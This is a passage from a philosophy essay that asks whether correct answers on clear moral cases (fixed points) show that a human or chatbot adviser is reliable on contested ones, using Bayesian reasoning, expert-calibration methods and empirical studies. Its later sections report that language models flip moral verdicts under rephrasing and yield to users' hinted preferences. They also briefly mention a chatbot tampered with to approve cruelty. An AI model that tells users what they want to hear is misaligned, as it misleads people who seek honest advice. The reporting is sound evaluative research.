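3. If nonnaturalism is true, only one system is true (or at most a few are), and its truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes.
4. So the odds that evolution led people to the true system are extremely low.
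5. So if nonnaturalism is true, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's moral beliefs were largely correct.

A belief that could be right only by such a coincidence is not knowledge, so the argument threatens the anchors along with our other moral beliefs. The first premise comes from Sharon Street, who holds that our concepts alone do not rule out that survival is bad, or that someone's help is a reason to hurt them in return. We may be sure that these claims are false, but on her view that certainty does not come from the concepts.

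Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reject this premise. If the fixed points are conceptual truths, no system that omits them could be the true morality for beings like us. It is then no coincidence that the true system condemns killing for fun, because any system that could be the true one must condemn it.

At best, this reply protects only the fixed points themselves. Suppose a moral system consisted of answers to twenty separate yes-or-no questions. There would be 2^20 possible systems, or just over a million. If the fixed points settled ten of the questions, 2^10 systems would remain, or 1,024. A debunker could repeat the argument for those, which differ only on the other ten questions. Any protection for a judge's other verdicts has to come from some further connection between them and the fixed points.

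### Did evolution also shape what seems conceptual?

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau recognise that a debunker could reply that evolution may also incline people to mistake certain moral claims for conceptual truths. They admit that this is possible but see little reason to believe it. Beliefs about which claims are conceptual truths are very abstract and unlikely to have affected how many children anyone raised. They think the ability to recognise such truths grew out of general powers of reasoning, as did the ability to do set theory or quantum physics, and those powers have proved reliable on many subjects.

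This is a good reply to someone who thinks that evolution selected directly for opinions about conceptual truth. But selection could also have influenced those opinions indirectly. If it gave people a strong revulsion at killing members of their own group, they would be bewildered when someone defended such a killing. Bewilderment is one of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's four signs of a conceptual truth, so even someone who reasons well could rely on an evolved reaction and wrongly classify the claim that such killing is wrong as a conceptual truth.

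McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, makes a similar point against philosophers who think people can reason their way free of evolution's influence. He argues that rational reflection about morality depends on a prior grasp of moral properties, and that evolution produced this grasp too. Set theorists also started from evolved abilities, such as sorting and counting objects. But debunkers can say that selection favoured accurate counting because miscounting predators was dangerous, whereas a moral belief could be useful without being accurate.

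It would help to know whether a person with normal reasoning but no moral feelings would find the fixed points obvious. If she did, that would suggest that understanding the concepts is enough to make them obvious. If she did not, the debunker would say that the rest of us rely on feeling. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could answer that she lacks the concept of wrongness, since their theory allows that some people do. So the result would not settle the matter unless someone could establish independently whether she had the concept.

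A tester doesn't have to prove that evolution didn't affect her sense of the concepts, just as she doesn't have to prove this about her eyesight. But she can't present the anchors as wholly independent of her moral reactions when those reactions are a large part of her evidence that the anchors are conceptual truths.

### Werner on authority

Even if she could overcome all of this and show that anyone who understands the concept of wrongness can know the fixed points, Preston Werner argues that nonnaturalists would still not have what they want. They believe that moral facts have real authority over what people should do, regardless of what anyone wants or thinks. Conceptual competence can guarantee that people apply their own moral concepts correctly in the clearest cases, but it cannot show that those concepts, rather than some rival set, pick out the features of acts that have this authority.

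This leaves the nonnaturalist with a dilemma. If a moral belief only has to be true to a concept to be correct, competence explains how people can avoid error, but the anti-moralist can avoid error just as easily with her concept of what is wrong-anti. If the concept must also have authority, competence no longer explains how people could know that their moral beliefs are correct. Evolution is then a problem again, because it may have influenced which concepts people have as well as how they apply them.

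In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) argues that even if our moral concepts fit the structure of reality better than rival ones, that would not settle whether to follow them. He uses an example from Matti Eklund in which two communities use the word "tasty" for different foods. The foods that one community likes all contain a certain chemical element, so its word picks out a more natural category, but nobody would conclude that this community has better taste in food. Similarly, he thinks that a person who knows both what she ought to do and what she "ought-twin" to do, by the standards of a rival concept, still has to decide which to follow. In his view, she can settle this only by forming an intention or commitment, not by learning more facts.

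The woman with the ailing father has probably made that commitment already. She wants to avoid wronging him and is not considering another standard, so an adviser who understands wrongness is more useful to her than one who understands only wrong-antiness. But if her brother asked why wrongness should guide the family at all, she could not answer him by citing the adviser's perfect score.

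## How much does a perfect score on the fixed points show?

Suppose the woman with the ailing father asks a chatbot about ten fixed points, and it gets them all right. She should trust its advice about the care home only slightly more than before, because most bad advisers would have done just as well. A wrong answer should lower her trust much more.

### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

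In this section, a reliable judge is one that usually gets contested cases right. How much a perfect score on the fixed points shows about a judge's reliability depends on how often reliable judges get perfect scores and how often unreliable ones do.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 of 200 advisers are reliable, and that 99 of the reliable advisers and 90 of the unreliable ones pass a test on fixed points. Of the 189 who pass, 99, or about 52%, are reliable. An adviser picked at random had a 50% chance of being reliable before the test, so passing raises that chance by only about two percentage points. Just one of the 11 who fail is reliable, so failing lowers the chance to about 9%.

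Statisticians summarise this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the judge is reliable divided by its probability if the judge is not. For a pass the ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. For a failure it is 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.1 to 1 after a pass and 0.1 to 1 after a failure. If the woman had initially given the chatbot only a 20% chance of being reliable, a pass would have raised that to about 22%.

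In the table, a judge is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable before the test, and reliable judges pass 99% of the time. Only the pass rate of unreliable judges varies. These numbers are also illustrative.

| Unreliable judges who pass | Chance that a judge who passes is reliable | Chance that a judge who fails is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52% | 9% |
| 50% | 66% | 2% |
| 5% | 95% | 1% |

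In special circumstances, a test on fixed points could be as good as the excellent test in the bottom row. Suppose a hospital learns that someone may have tampered with its chatbot so that it approves of cruelty. A chatbot altered in this way would nearly always fail the test, so a pass would be very reassuring. The woman has different worries about her advisers. A priest might give too little weight to her exhaustion, a friend might tell her what she wants to hear, and a chatbot might overlook what her father would have chosen. Each could have that fault and still condemn killing for fun.

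Nobody knows the real pass rates. To measure them, someone would have to sort judges by how well they do on contested cases, and the answers to those are in dispute. But a tester can find out how many judges pass overall, and that puts a ceiling on what a pass is worth. Let *R* mean that a judge is reliable. Then:

P(*R* given a pass) ≤ P(*R*) / P(pass)

When nearly every judge passes a test, passing it can't be strong evidence that a judge is reliable, whatever the reason they pass. If half of all judges are reliable and 95% of all judges pass, a pass can raise the chance that a judge is reliable from 50% to at most 53%. If 99% pass, it can raise that chance to at most 50.5%. The chance reaches these maximums only if every reliable judge passes.

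How much a failure shows depends on how often reliable judges fail. A reliable judge may fail for an innocent reason, such as being an error theorist, misreading the story, or rejecting an anchor because it contradicts the others. If five of the 100 reliable advisers failed for such reasons instead of one, an adviser who failed would have a 33% chance of being reliable instead of 9%. That is a good reason to ask for an explanation before dismissing anyone. If the adviser has understood the question and still sees nothing wrong with mocking a frail patient, the innocent explanations are ruled out and the chance is closer to 9%.

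A long series of passes could be strong evidence even if each pass is weak evidence. If a reliable judge had a 99% chance of passing each question and an unreliable judge had a 90% chance, then each correct answer would multiply the odds that a judge is reliable by 1.1. Thirty-one correct answers would multiply them by about 19, raising the chance of reliability from 50% to 95%. This requires the questions to be independent, meaning that once we know whether a judge is reliable, its answer to one question doesn't help us predict its answer to another. Most fixed points don't meet this condition, because so many of them are near-duplicates.

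### What a run of correct answers rules out

Instead of sorting judges into reliable and unreliable, a tester could try to estimate how often a judge makes mistakes. Ten correct answers out of ten leave room for quite a high error rate. A judge who gets 26% of questions wrong has a 74% chance of getting any one of them right, and a chance of 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%, of getting ten right in a row. Statisticians therefore say that a perfect score on ten independent questions gives a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the error rate. For *n* questions the bound is

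1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. It falls to about 3% for 100 questions and 1% for 300.

The bound applies only to the kind of question the tester sampled. If a chatbot answers 300 randomly chosen questions about gratuitous cruelty without a mistake, she can infer that it would get very few such questions wrong. She can't infer from that sample alone how well it would answer questions about assisted suicide.

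Near-duplicates make the bound weaker even for the questions that the tester did sample. As an illustration, suppose she writes 100 questions in ten groups of ten, and that a judge's results on questions in the same group have a correlation of 0.8. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish gives the "design effect", the factor by which she should divide the number of questions to find how many independent ones they are worth:

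1 + (10 − 1) × 0.8 = 8.2, and 100 / 8.2 ≈ 12.

With a perfect score, the upper bound on the error rate is then roughly 22% instead of 3%. Writing more questions of the same ten kinds hardly helps. A thousand questions in ten groups of a hundred would count as about 12.5 independent questions, and adding more to those groups would not raise that number. Adding ten new groups of ten questions, each group about something different, would bring the equivalent number of independent questions to about 24. Counting principles instead of sentences gives a rough idea of how many groups there are.

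Questions that share a cause also provide less information in real tests of experts. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examined three social science studies whose test questions often shared a cause, such as questions about the same economic indicator in several regions. By its baseline estimates, sets of 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

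Calleo also shows that correlated questions can make a good judge look bad. One surprising event may make an expert wrong about several regions at once, and a tester who counts these as separate mistakes will judge the expert too harshly. In simulations, the usual scoring method rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. Similarly, a judge who takes "wrong" to mean "illegal" might miss a dozen anchors because of that one misunderstanding.

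Even independent questions can be too easy to be useful. Psychologists who design exams use item response theory, which models how likely a person of a given ability is to answer each question correctly. In its simplest version, a question that a person has probability *p* of getting right carries *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about that person's ability. A question they get right half the time carries 0.25 units, and one they get right 99% of the time carries 0.0099, so a tester would need about 25 of the easier questions to learn as much as she could from one of the harder ones.

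The probability *p* depends on the judge as well as the question. If a judge were so callous that he had only an even chance of condemning torture for fun, we would learn a lot from his answer. Fixed points can therefore help distinguish terrible judges from mediocre ones, but they are poor at distinguishing mediocre judges from excellent ones.

A tester could learn more by asking harder questions, but would usually be less sure of the answers. Item response theory assumes that success on easy and hard questions depends on the same ability, but a perfect score on the easy ones can't confirm that.

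### Cooke's method

Known answers have helped people choose advisers in other fields. The best example is a method that Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s for combining experts' opinions, which governments and scientists have used to study melting ice sheets, volcanic eruptions and diseases spread by food. It works as follows:

1. Experts answer a set of calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows the true values or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them.
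2. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.
3. The analyst scores the expert's accuracy by checking whether the true values fall in these ranges as often as they should. Out of 20 true values, one should be below the low value, one above the high value, and nine on each side of the middle estimate between them.
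4. The analyst also scores how informative the answers are, since an expert can easily be accurate by giving enormous ranges.
5. The two scores, multiplied together, determine how much weight the expert gets when the analyst combines the panel's answers to the questions of real interest. Experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a food safety study. The analysts asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. An expert was unlikely to know this figure, but someone who understood the field could give a sensible range.

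To check the weights, Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's questions and tested them on the rest. In 42 of the 49 studies, the weighted panels got a better combined score than equally weighted panels. On average, their score was 1.63 times as high. If weighting made no difference, the chance of a result this lopsided would be less than one in five million.

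They also checked whether some experts were really better or just lucky. For each study, they shuffled the answers among the experts 1,000 times and measured the average accuracy of the shuffled panels. The real panel beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would have produced that result in only two or three.

This is good evidence that performance on some questions can predict performance on others, but the weights were tested on calibration questions. Colson and Cooke acknowledge in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that analysts can rarely check the weights against the questions they hired the experts to answer. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 16 calibration questions, eight of the 20 experts received weight on at least one set of 13 of those questions. Seven of those eight received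 all the weight on some sets and none on others.

A moral tester could copy this check by using half her anchors to choose an adviser and the other half to test him. If he did well again, she would learn that success on some anchors predicts success on others. She would still need a reason to think it predicts success on the question about the care home.

### How fixed points differ from Cooke's questions

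About three quarters of the 530 experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level. Some may have failed only because their questions were correlated, but the test was clearly hard enough to tell experts apart, whereas almost no one fails a test on fixed points.

Cooke's method was designed for calibration questions that meet certain requirements beyond having known answers. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) sets out these requirements, and fixed points do badly on most of them.

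| Calibration questions should | Fixed points |
|---|---|
| Have answers that the experts don't know | Nearly every judge knows the accepted answer |
| Come from the same field as the questions of interest | They concern morality, but killing for fun has little in common with caring for a parent |
| Have the same format as the questions of interest | They ask what is pro tanto wrong, while most people want to know what to do |
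| Require judgment under uncertainty, not just memory | A judge can repeat what everyone says |
| Be diverse | Many are about cruelty |

Hanea and Nane interpret "the same field" strictly. They say that questions about outbreaks in single Dutch provinces may count as only an adjacent subject when the question of interest is how many people will catch salmonella in the whole of the Netherlands. They add that nobody yet knows how well experts can extend their knowledge to adjacent subjects. The move from killing for recreation to helping a dying patient who asks for death looks much larger than the move from a province to a country.

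They are just as strict about format, because they see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite a couple of studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities vary together. By analogy, a judge who is good at spotting considerations may be poor at weighing them, and most fixed points test only the spotting.

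A tester can fix some of these problems. For example, she could describe a care worker who tells visitors amusing stories about a resident's accidents while the resident listens, and ask the judge how the manager should respond. To answer well, the judge has to notice the humiliation without being given the word "humiliate". The right answer is still fairly certain, but the judge can rely less on memory than if the tester had simply stated the fixed point. She could also ask how confident the judge is, as Cooke does, and mark the judge down for being equally certain about everything.

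The lack of failures is harder for her to fix. If her advisers all get full marks, she has no differences to turn into weights, even if they differ greatly in how well they would handle her real question. Zheng and Zhang (2026) illustrate the problem in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*. They adapted Cooke's method to panels of language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and tested them on multiple-choice exams in academic and professional subjects. They used part of each exam to set the weights and the rest to test the panel. With three strong models of similar quality, weighting made almost no difference on the easier exam. The weighted panel got 94.0% right, and a simple majority vote got 94.2%. Weighting helped more with seven models of mixed quality. On a harder exam, the weighted panel got 87.8% right, compared with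 83.8% for a panel with equal weights, though the best single model did as well as the weighted panel.

### Moral philosophers and the order of questions

If getting clear cases right were a good sign of skill with harder ones, moral philosophers should do well. Nearly all of them would presumably condemn killing for fun, and they have spent years thinking about difficult cases. Researchers can't simply mark their answers to the difficult cases, but they can check whether those answers change for reasons that shouldn't matter.

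In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order in which people read pairs of moral stories. In the best-known pair, a runaway railway car will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In Switch, someone can divert the car onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a person into its path. Order affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. It also affected which principles philosophers accepted afterwards. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In one order, 62% of philosophers endorsed this doctrine, compared with 46% in the other.

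Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the experiment with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each act from 1, "extremely morally good", to 7, "extremely morally bad". Switch's average rating went from slightly good (3.2) when it came first to slightly bad (4.2) when it followed a story like Push. Push's average changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. Among people who read Switch first, 24% gave both acts the same rating, compared with 45% of those who read Push first. So at least a fifth of participants would have changed their answer on whether the two acts are morally alike if they had read the stories in the other order.

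The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. In one story, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone intervenes. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the researchers described the results of such programmes as lives saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 79% when the same results were described as deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

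Some people might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the two descriptions different and could make it reasonable to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, partly because when participants read a second story with the opposite wording, their answers moved towards the choice that the first wording had encouraged. They also found no sign that expertise helped. Philosophers who specialised in ethics, called themselves experts on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion were affected about as much as the rest. So were participants who had to wait and were asked to consider other ways of describing the case.

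Later studies are slightly more favorable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of irrelevant influence. The choice between a certain and a risky rescue again had a large effect on both groups. In another story, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to say he should do it when the question mentioned the five lives saved than when it mentioned the fisherman's death. The wording had no significant effect on the philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann accept that the philosophers' advantage in this case might not survive a stricter statistical test, and overall the difference between the groups was not significant. They conclude that nobody can predict, without experiments, where philosophers will do better.

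Agreement about a case doesn't guarantee that verdicts on it are robust. Most laypeople and most moral philosophers think it wrong to push a heavy person in front of a train to save five others. But *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* reports that people rated pushing more favourably when the story included extra options that should have made no difference.

In these experiments, people usually judged short stories within a minute or two, whereas philosophers develop their published views over years and in response to critics. An effect on average ratings also doesn't mean every philosopher was swayed. And none of the experiments asked about killing for recreation, so they don't compare clear and contested cases directly. They do show that people can have every sign of moral competence that a fixed-point test checks for, as well as a doctorate in the subject, and still let the order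 of two stories influence their verdicts.

### Language models on clear and contested cases

Researchers have made the comparison more directly for language models. In an early example, the MoralChoice survey, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*) gave 28 models 687 moral scenarios with a clear answer and 680 without one, using Bernard Gert's ten moral rules as a guide. In a typical clear scenario, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run him over. In an ambiguous one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The researchers asked each question in six forms because models' answers can depend on the wording or on which option comes first.

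On the clear scenarios, most models usually chose the commonsense answer. The main exceptions were the smallest models, though at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred cheating in a few scenarios about sports and games, such as taking a shortcut in a marathon. On the ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, which seems appropriate, but some had clear preferences, which differed between models. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.75 between their choices. None of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second group, mainly models that anyone could download.

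A tester in 2023 who used only the clear scenarios could have given high marks to two models that would have advised her quite differently about her dying mother. She also couldn't have taken the agreement among the four models as a sign that they were right. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that it came from training the models to match human preferences. If so, the four models did not reach their answers independently.

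Companies have since replaced all these models with far more capable ones, but later studies still find faults that questions about fixed points would probably miss. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. In moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias than people did, favouring doing nothing over acting more often. Their second study, with 490 participants, found this bias again. It also found that, unlike people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse the advice.

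A chatbot with the second bias might answer "no" whether the woman asked "Should I move my father into a home?" or "Should I keep him at home?" A test on fixed points could easily miss both biases. Most of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's examples are of wrongful actions, so a judge who always favoured doing nothing would get most of them right. If the tester phrased them as requests for permission, such as "May I humiliate him for fun?", a judge who always said "no" would do equally well. The tester should therefore vary the wording and include cases in which doing nothing is clearly wrong, such as walking past a toddler drowning in a shallow pond.

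Models can also be overconfident. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Larger models shared the general preferences of people around the world, such as saving more lives, but the models' preferences were almost absolute, while people's were a matter of degree. A fixed-point test can't detect this overconfidence, because a judge should be certain about fixed points.

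The most informative recent comparison of clear and ambiguous cases is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026). It uses personal conflicts like those on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers rewrote the stories without changing the underlying conflict and collected 129,156 judgments from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Superficial changes reversed 7.5% of the verdicts, no more than expected from chance, since the models changed their verdicts 4% to 13% of the time when asked the same question again. Telling the story from a different point of view reversed 24.3%.

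The reversals were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, so a model that was steady on the easy conflicts could be unsteady on the ones where people most need advice. When a model contradicted itself on being asked about a case again, rewriting the case also tended to change its verdict.

Reversals put a lower limit on a judge's error rate even when nobody knows the right answers. If two versions of a story deserve the same verdict and a judge gives them different ones, at least one verdict is wrong. A reversal rate of 24.3% therefore implies an average error rate of at least 12% across the two versions. This assumes that the point of view makes no moral difference, which may not always be true. A reader may reasonably suspect that a narrator has left out something embarrassing, and a different narrator would have different things to leave out. The percentages also come from tests of four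 models that are no longer the latest, so they may not hold for the chatbot a tester is using.

Pressure from the user is another source of instability. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) nudged nine models towards different answers. On factual questions, the models moved towards the correct answer more readily than away from it, by a ratio of 1.58. On moral questions the ratio was 1.04, so they gave in about equally in both directions. The ratio was 0.94 on the moral questions where at least seven of the nine models had originally agreed, so the effect isn't limited to ambiguous questions. A correct answer to a neutral question is therefore weak evidence of what a model will say to a user who clearly wants a different one.

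The woman can try some of these checks on her own question about the care home. She can ask it several times, tell the story once as herself and once as her father, and hint in one conversation that she hopes for one answer and in another that she hopes for the opposite. A chatbot that always gives the same verdict could still be wrong. But if its verdict depends on who tells the story or what she seems to want, she should give it little weight, however well the chatbot did on the fixed points.

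## Are the fixed points varied enough to bear on contested questions?

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau expect the fixed points to help people examine the rest of their moral beliefs, "certifying some, and rejecting others". But they call it an open question how much further knowledge people can infer from the fixed points.

They don't give an example of a belief that conflicts with the fixed points, but it is easy to think of one. Suppose a landlord thinks he may turn a family away because of their skin colour. One of the fixed points is that it is pro tanto wrong to impose severe burdens on people simply because of how they look, and having nowhere to live is a severe burden. If the landlord can't offer any other reason, he has to give up his belief.

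Facts can extend this reach. The slaveholder of the 1830s could accept the same fixed point because he believed that the people he enslaved had lesser abilities. Evidence that they did not would refute that excuse, but he could then say that his plantation would go bankrupt without slaves. Avoiding bankruptcy is more than a mild desire, and none of the ten examples rules out this new excuse. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could add a claim that does, but someone could accept all ten current examples and still defend slavery.

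### What the ten examples cover

Six of the ten fixed points say that some kind of act is pro tanto wrong. The other four use different moral ideas: that gratitude can be admirable, that there is some reason to help when helping is easy, that one should act justly when doing so requires no sacrifice, and that other people's interests sometimes outweigh one's own. This variety matters less for testing than it may seem to, because Cuneo and Shafer-Landau allow people to restate the claims in other moral terms, such as better and worse. For example, "It is wrong to humiliate people for pleasure" and "it is bad to humiliate people for pleasure" test much the same thing.

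The subjects of the claims matter more, and here the list has large gaps. The table pairs some disputed questions with the closest example for each.

| Disputed question | Closest example | What the example leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| May people eat meat? | Torturing others because they have inconvenienced you | Whether "others" includes animals, and how much a good meal can justify |
| Is abortion wrong? | Killing a fellow person for recreation | Whether a fetus is a person, and which reasons could justify ending its life |
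| May a doctor help a patient to die? | Killing a fellow person for recreation | Whether the patient's own wish removes the objection |
| What should people give up for the sake of those not yet born? | Helping people in distress at very little cost | Whether people who don't exist yet have any claim, and what to do when the cost is high |
| Should the state tax large inheritances? | Acting justly when it costs nothing | What justice requires |

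These gaps would matter less if skill in one area of morality guaranteed skill in the others. But in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi suggests that someone could be an expert on the ethics of war or corporate accounting and be no more reliable than the average person on other moral questions. He also points out that nearly everyone knows there is a moral presumption against deceiving or injuring people and in favour of keeping promises, so an expert must know much more than that.

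A tester could fill some of the gaps herself. The claim that it is wrong to torture a cat for fun seems about as certain as anything on the list. So does the claim that it is wrong to bury poison where it will kill people in two hundred years, just to save a short drive to the dump. A judge who gave no weight to animals or future people would fail these questions, which would be useful to know. But the new questions cover only easy cases. A judge who condemns torturing the cat could still take either side on whether cheap chicken justifies factory farming.

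### Rival theories that fit the same list

The fixed points do exclude some views. Nihilists reject them all, although Evers and Streumer showed that an error theorist can accept the conditional versions. Egoists might agree that torture is wrong, since it usually turns out badly for the torturer, but they reject the claim about other people's interests. The fixed points also exclude immoralists who admire cruelty. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau challenge these immoralists to defend a general way to identify correct moral principles that would yield the norms they favour, and doubt that they can.

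The fixed points rule out nihilism and the admiration of cruelty, but few people would consult those views on a contested question such as whether to move their father into a care home. Most of the theories that informed and careful people defend are consistent with the fixed points. Kantians believe people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, and should never treat a person merely as a means. Rule utilitarians believe in following the rules that would do the most good if nearly everyone accepted them. Followers of W. D. Ross weigh his basic duties against each other case by case. All three can condemn recreational killing, cruelty for pleasure and promises broken for convenience.

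They start to disagree soon afterwards. Kant held that lying is always wrong, even to a would-be murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Ross disagreed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains, because he thought the benefit of such a lie could far outweigh its wrongness. A rule utilitarian would presumably want a rule against lying that has an exception for murderers. Many modern Kantians think Kant misapplied his own theory here. Even so, Kant could have answered all ten questions correctly and still given advice that most people find appalling.

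The fixed points underdetermine moral theory, meaning that rival theories fit them equally well. We would expect a judge to answer them correctly whether it reasoned like Kant, like Ross or like a rule utilitarian, so its correct answers don't help a tester tell which way it reasons.

Act utilitarians are a harder case. They think an act is right if it produces at least as much happiness overall as anything else the person could have done, and wrong if it doesn't. Suppose a care worker humiliates a resident on camera and a million strangers enjoy the video. If their enjoyment outweighs the resident's misery and any other harm, an act utilitarian has to say the worker acted rightly. This verdict is alarming, but it doesn't conflict with the fixed point, which implies only that humiliating people for pleasure is pro tanto wrong. The act utilitarian can say that the resident's misery counted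 against the act.

Act utilitarians have more trouble with a case in which the victim feels no distress. Suppose care home staff mock a resident whose dementia prevents him from understanding what they are doing, and nobody else finds out. If happiness is all that matters, the mockery does him no harm, and the staff's amusement counts in its favour. An act utilitarian could insist that nobody can humiliate a man who doesn't feel humiliated, but many relatives of people with dementia would disagree. Or she could say that the mockery will make the staff crueller to other residents. That may well be true, but then whether the mockery is wrong depends on a prediction about other people.

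Ross (1930) describes a similar case about promises in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*. Two men are dying alone together, and one could still keep a promise he made to the other. Breaking it would not weaken anyone's general confidence in promises, the harm utilitarians usually cite. Ross thinks anyone who concludes that the duty has therefore disappeared has not reflected on what a promise is.

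Utilitarians who count things besides happiness as good or bad in themselves can avoid the problem by counting humiliation or broken promises as bad. An act utilitarian who cares only about happiness probably fails the question about humiliation if it covers people who feel nothing, but careful people don't all agree on that version of the question. Swinburne could still say she has a moral outlook if she rejects the claim, since he requires her to accept only almost all of the fixed points. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau might read the claim narrowly, because they want to leave open whether one of the traditional theories explains the whole list.

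### Weighing a promise against someone's need

A simple model shows how two judges can agree on the fixed points and disagree about what to do. Suppose that each consideration for or against an act has a weight, and that a judge adds up the weights on each side. Let *s* be +1 for a consideration that counts in favour of the act and −1 for one that counts against it, and let *w* be its weight. The judge recommends the act if

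*s*₁*w*₁ + *s*₂*w*₂ + … > 0.

A pro tanto fixed point settles only the sign. For a broken promise, *s* = −1, and *w* can be any positive number.

Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. That morning, an elderly neighbour in pain asks for a lift to a clinic, and she can't do both. She asks Clara and Martin for advice. Both give the neighbour's need a weight of 5, but Clara gives the promise a weight of 1 and Martin gives it a weight of 6.

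- Clara's total for breaking the promise is 5 − 1 = 4, so she recommends driving the neighbour.
- Martin's total is 5 − 6 = −1, so he recommends helping the friend.

Both accept that it is pro tanto wrong to break a promise for convenience, and that there is some reason to help people in distress when helping is easy. They would get the same score on Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's list. With more considerations, there is more room to disagree. Ten considerations with different weights can be ranked by importance in 3,628,800 ways, and knowing whether each one counts for or against an act does not rule out any of those rankings.

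Ross has an example with a narrower margin. A man can keep a promise and produce 1,000 units of good for the person he made it to, or break it and produce 1,001 units for someone else. Ross thinks he should keep it, and that only a much greater difference would justify breaking it. Utilitarians reply that a broken promise also damages people's trust in promises, and that this damage could easily outweigh the one extra unit. Ross answers that we can increase the good produced by breaking the promise until it slightly outweighs that damage too. Utilitarians must then accept that the man should break his promise for a tiny surplus.

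This is a good argument against giving promises no weight of their own, but Ross doesn't say how much weight they have. One of his followers might add 50 units to the 1,000 units of good that keeping this promise produces, and another might add 500. If breaking it would produce 1,200 units, the first will break it, because 1,050 is less than 1,200, and the second will keep it, because 1,500 is more.

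Ross had complete confidence in general duties, which are claims like the fixed points, but he did not expect to derive verdicts from them. He thought a person's judgment about what to do in a particular situation is never more than a probable opinion. He compared it to judging a poem. A reader may see that some of the poem's qualities are beautiful and others are not, but cannot prove from those qualities how beautiful the poem is as a whole.

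The model is too simple in at least one respect, because some promises weigh more than others. Ross wrote that helping someone takes priority over a promise only when the good is very great and the promise "comparatively trivial". McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, describes two ways to read this. Ross may mean only that the promise must be weak compared with the need on the other side, which fits the model. Or he may mean that the promise must be trivial as promises go, so that no amount of good could justify breaking a really solemn one, and no finite number could represent that promise's weight. McNaughton finds this second view unattractive for promises but more plausible for killing an innocent child. The fixed points are compatible with both readings.

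### Comparisons that nearly everyone accepts

If pro tanto claims don't test weights, a tester might look for fixed points that do. Two of the ten examples seem to compare weights, including the claim that the interests of others are sometimes morally weightier than our own. But someone who would give up a sip of coffee to save a million lives, and would never give up anything more, could accept that claim, so agreeing with it shows little about how much weight a judge gives to others' interests.

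The other is that it is wrong to satisfy a mild desire if this requires killing many innocent people. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say only that this is pro tanto wrong, so a judge passes if it gives the deaths any positive weight. Dropping "pro tanto" makes the claim more demanding. Suppose the mild desire has a weight of 1 and "many" means 1,000 people. The deaths then outweigh the desire as long as each has a weight of more than 0.001, so a judge could give one innocent life less than a hundredth of the weight of a mild desire and still pass.

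The tester can do better by changing the numbers. It seems just as certain that it is wrong to kill *one* innocent person to satisfy a mild desire, and this requires a single death to weigh more than 1. She can then strengthen the desire. It is wrong to kill an innocent person to inherit a fortune or to cure one's own backache. Nearly everyone would accept these claims too, and each raises the minimum weight, so some judges who passed the original question would fail these.

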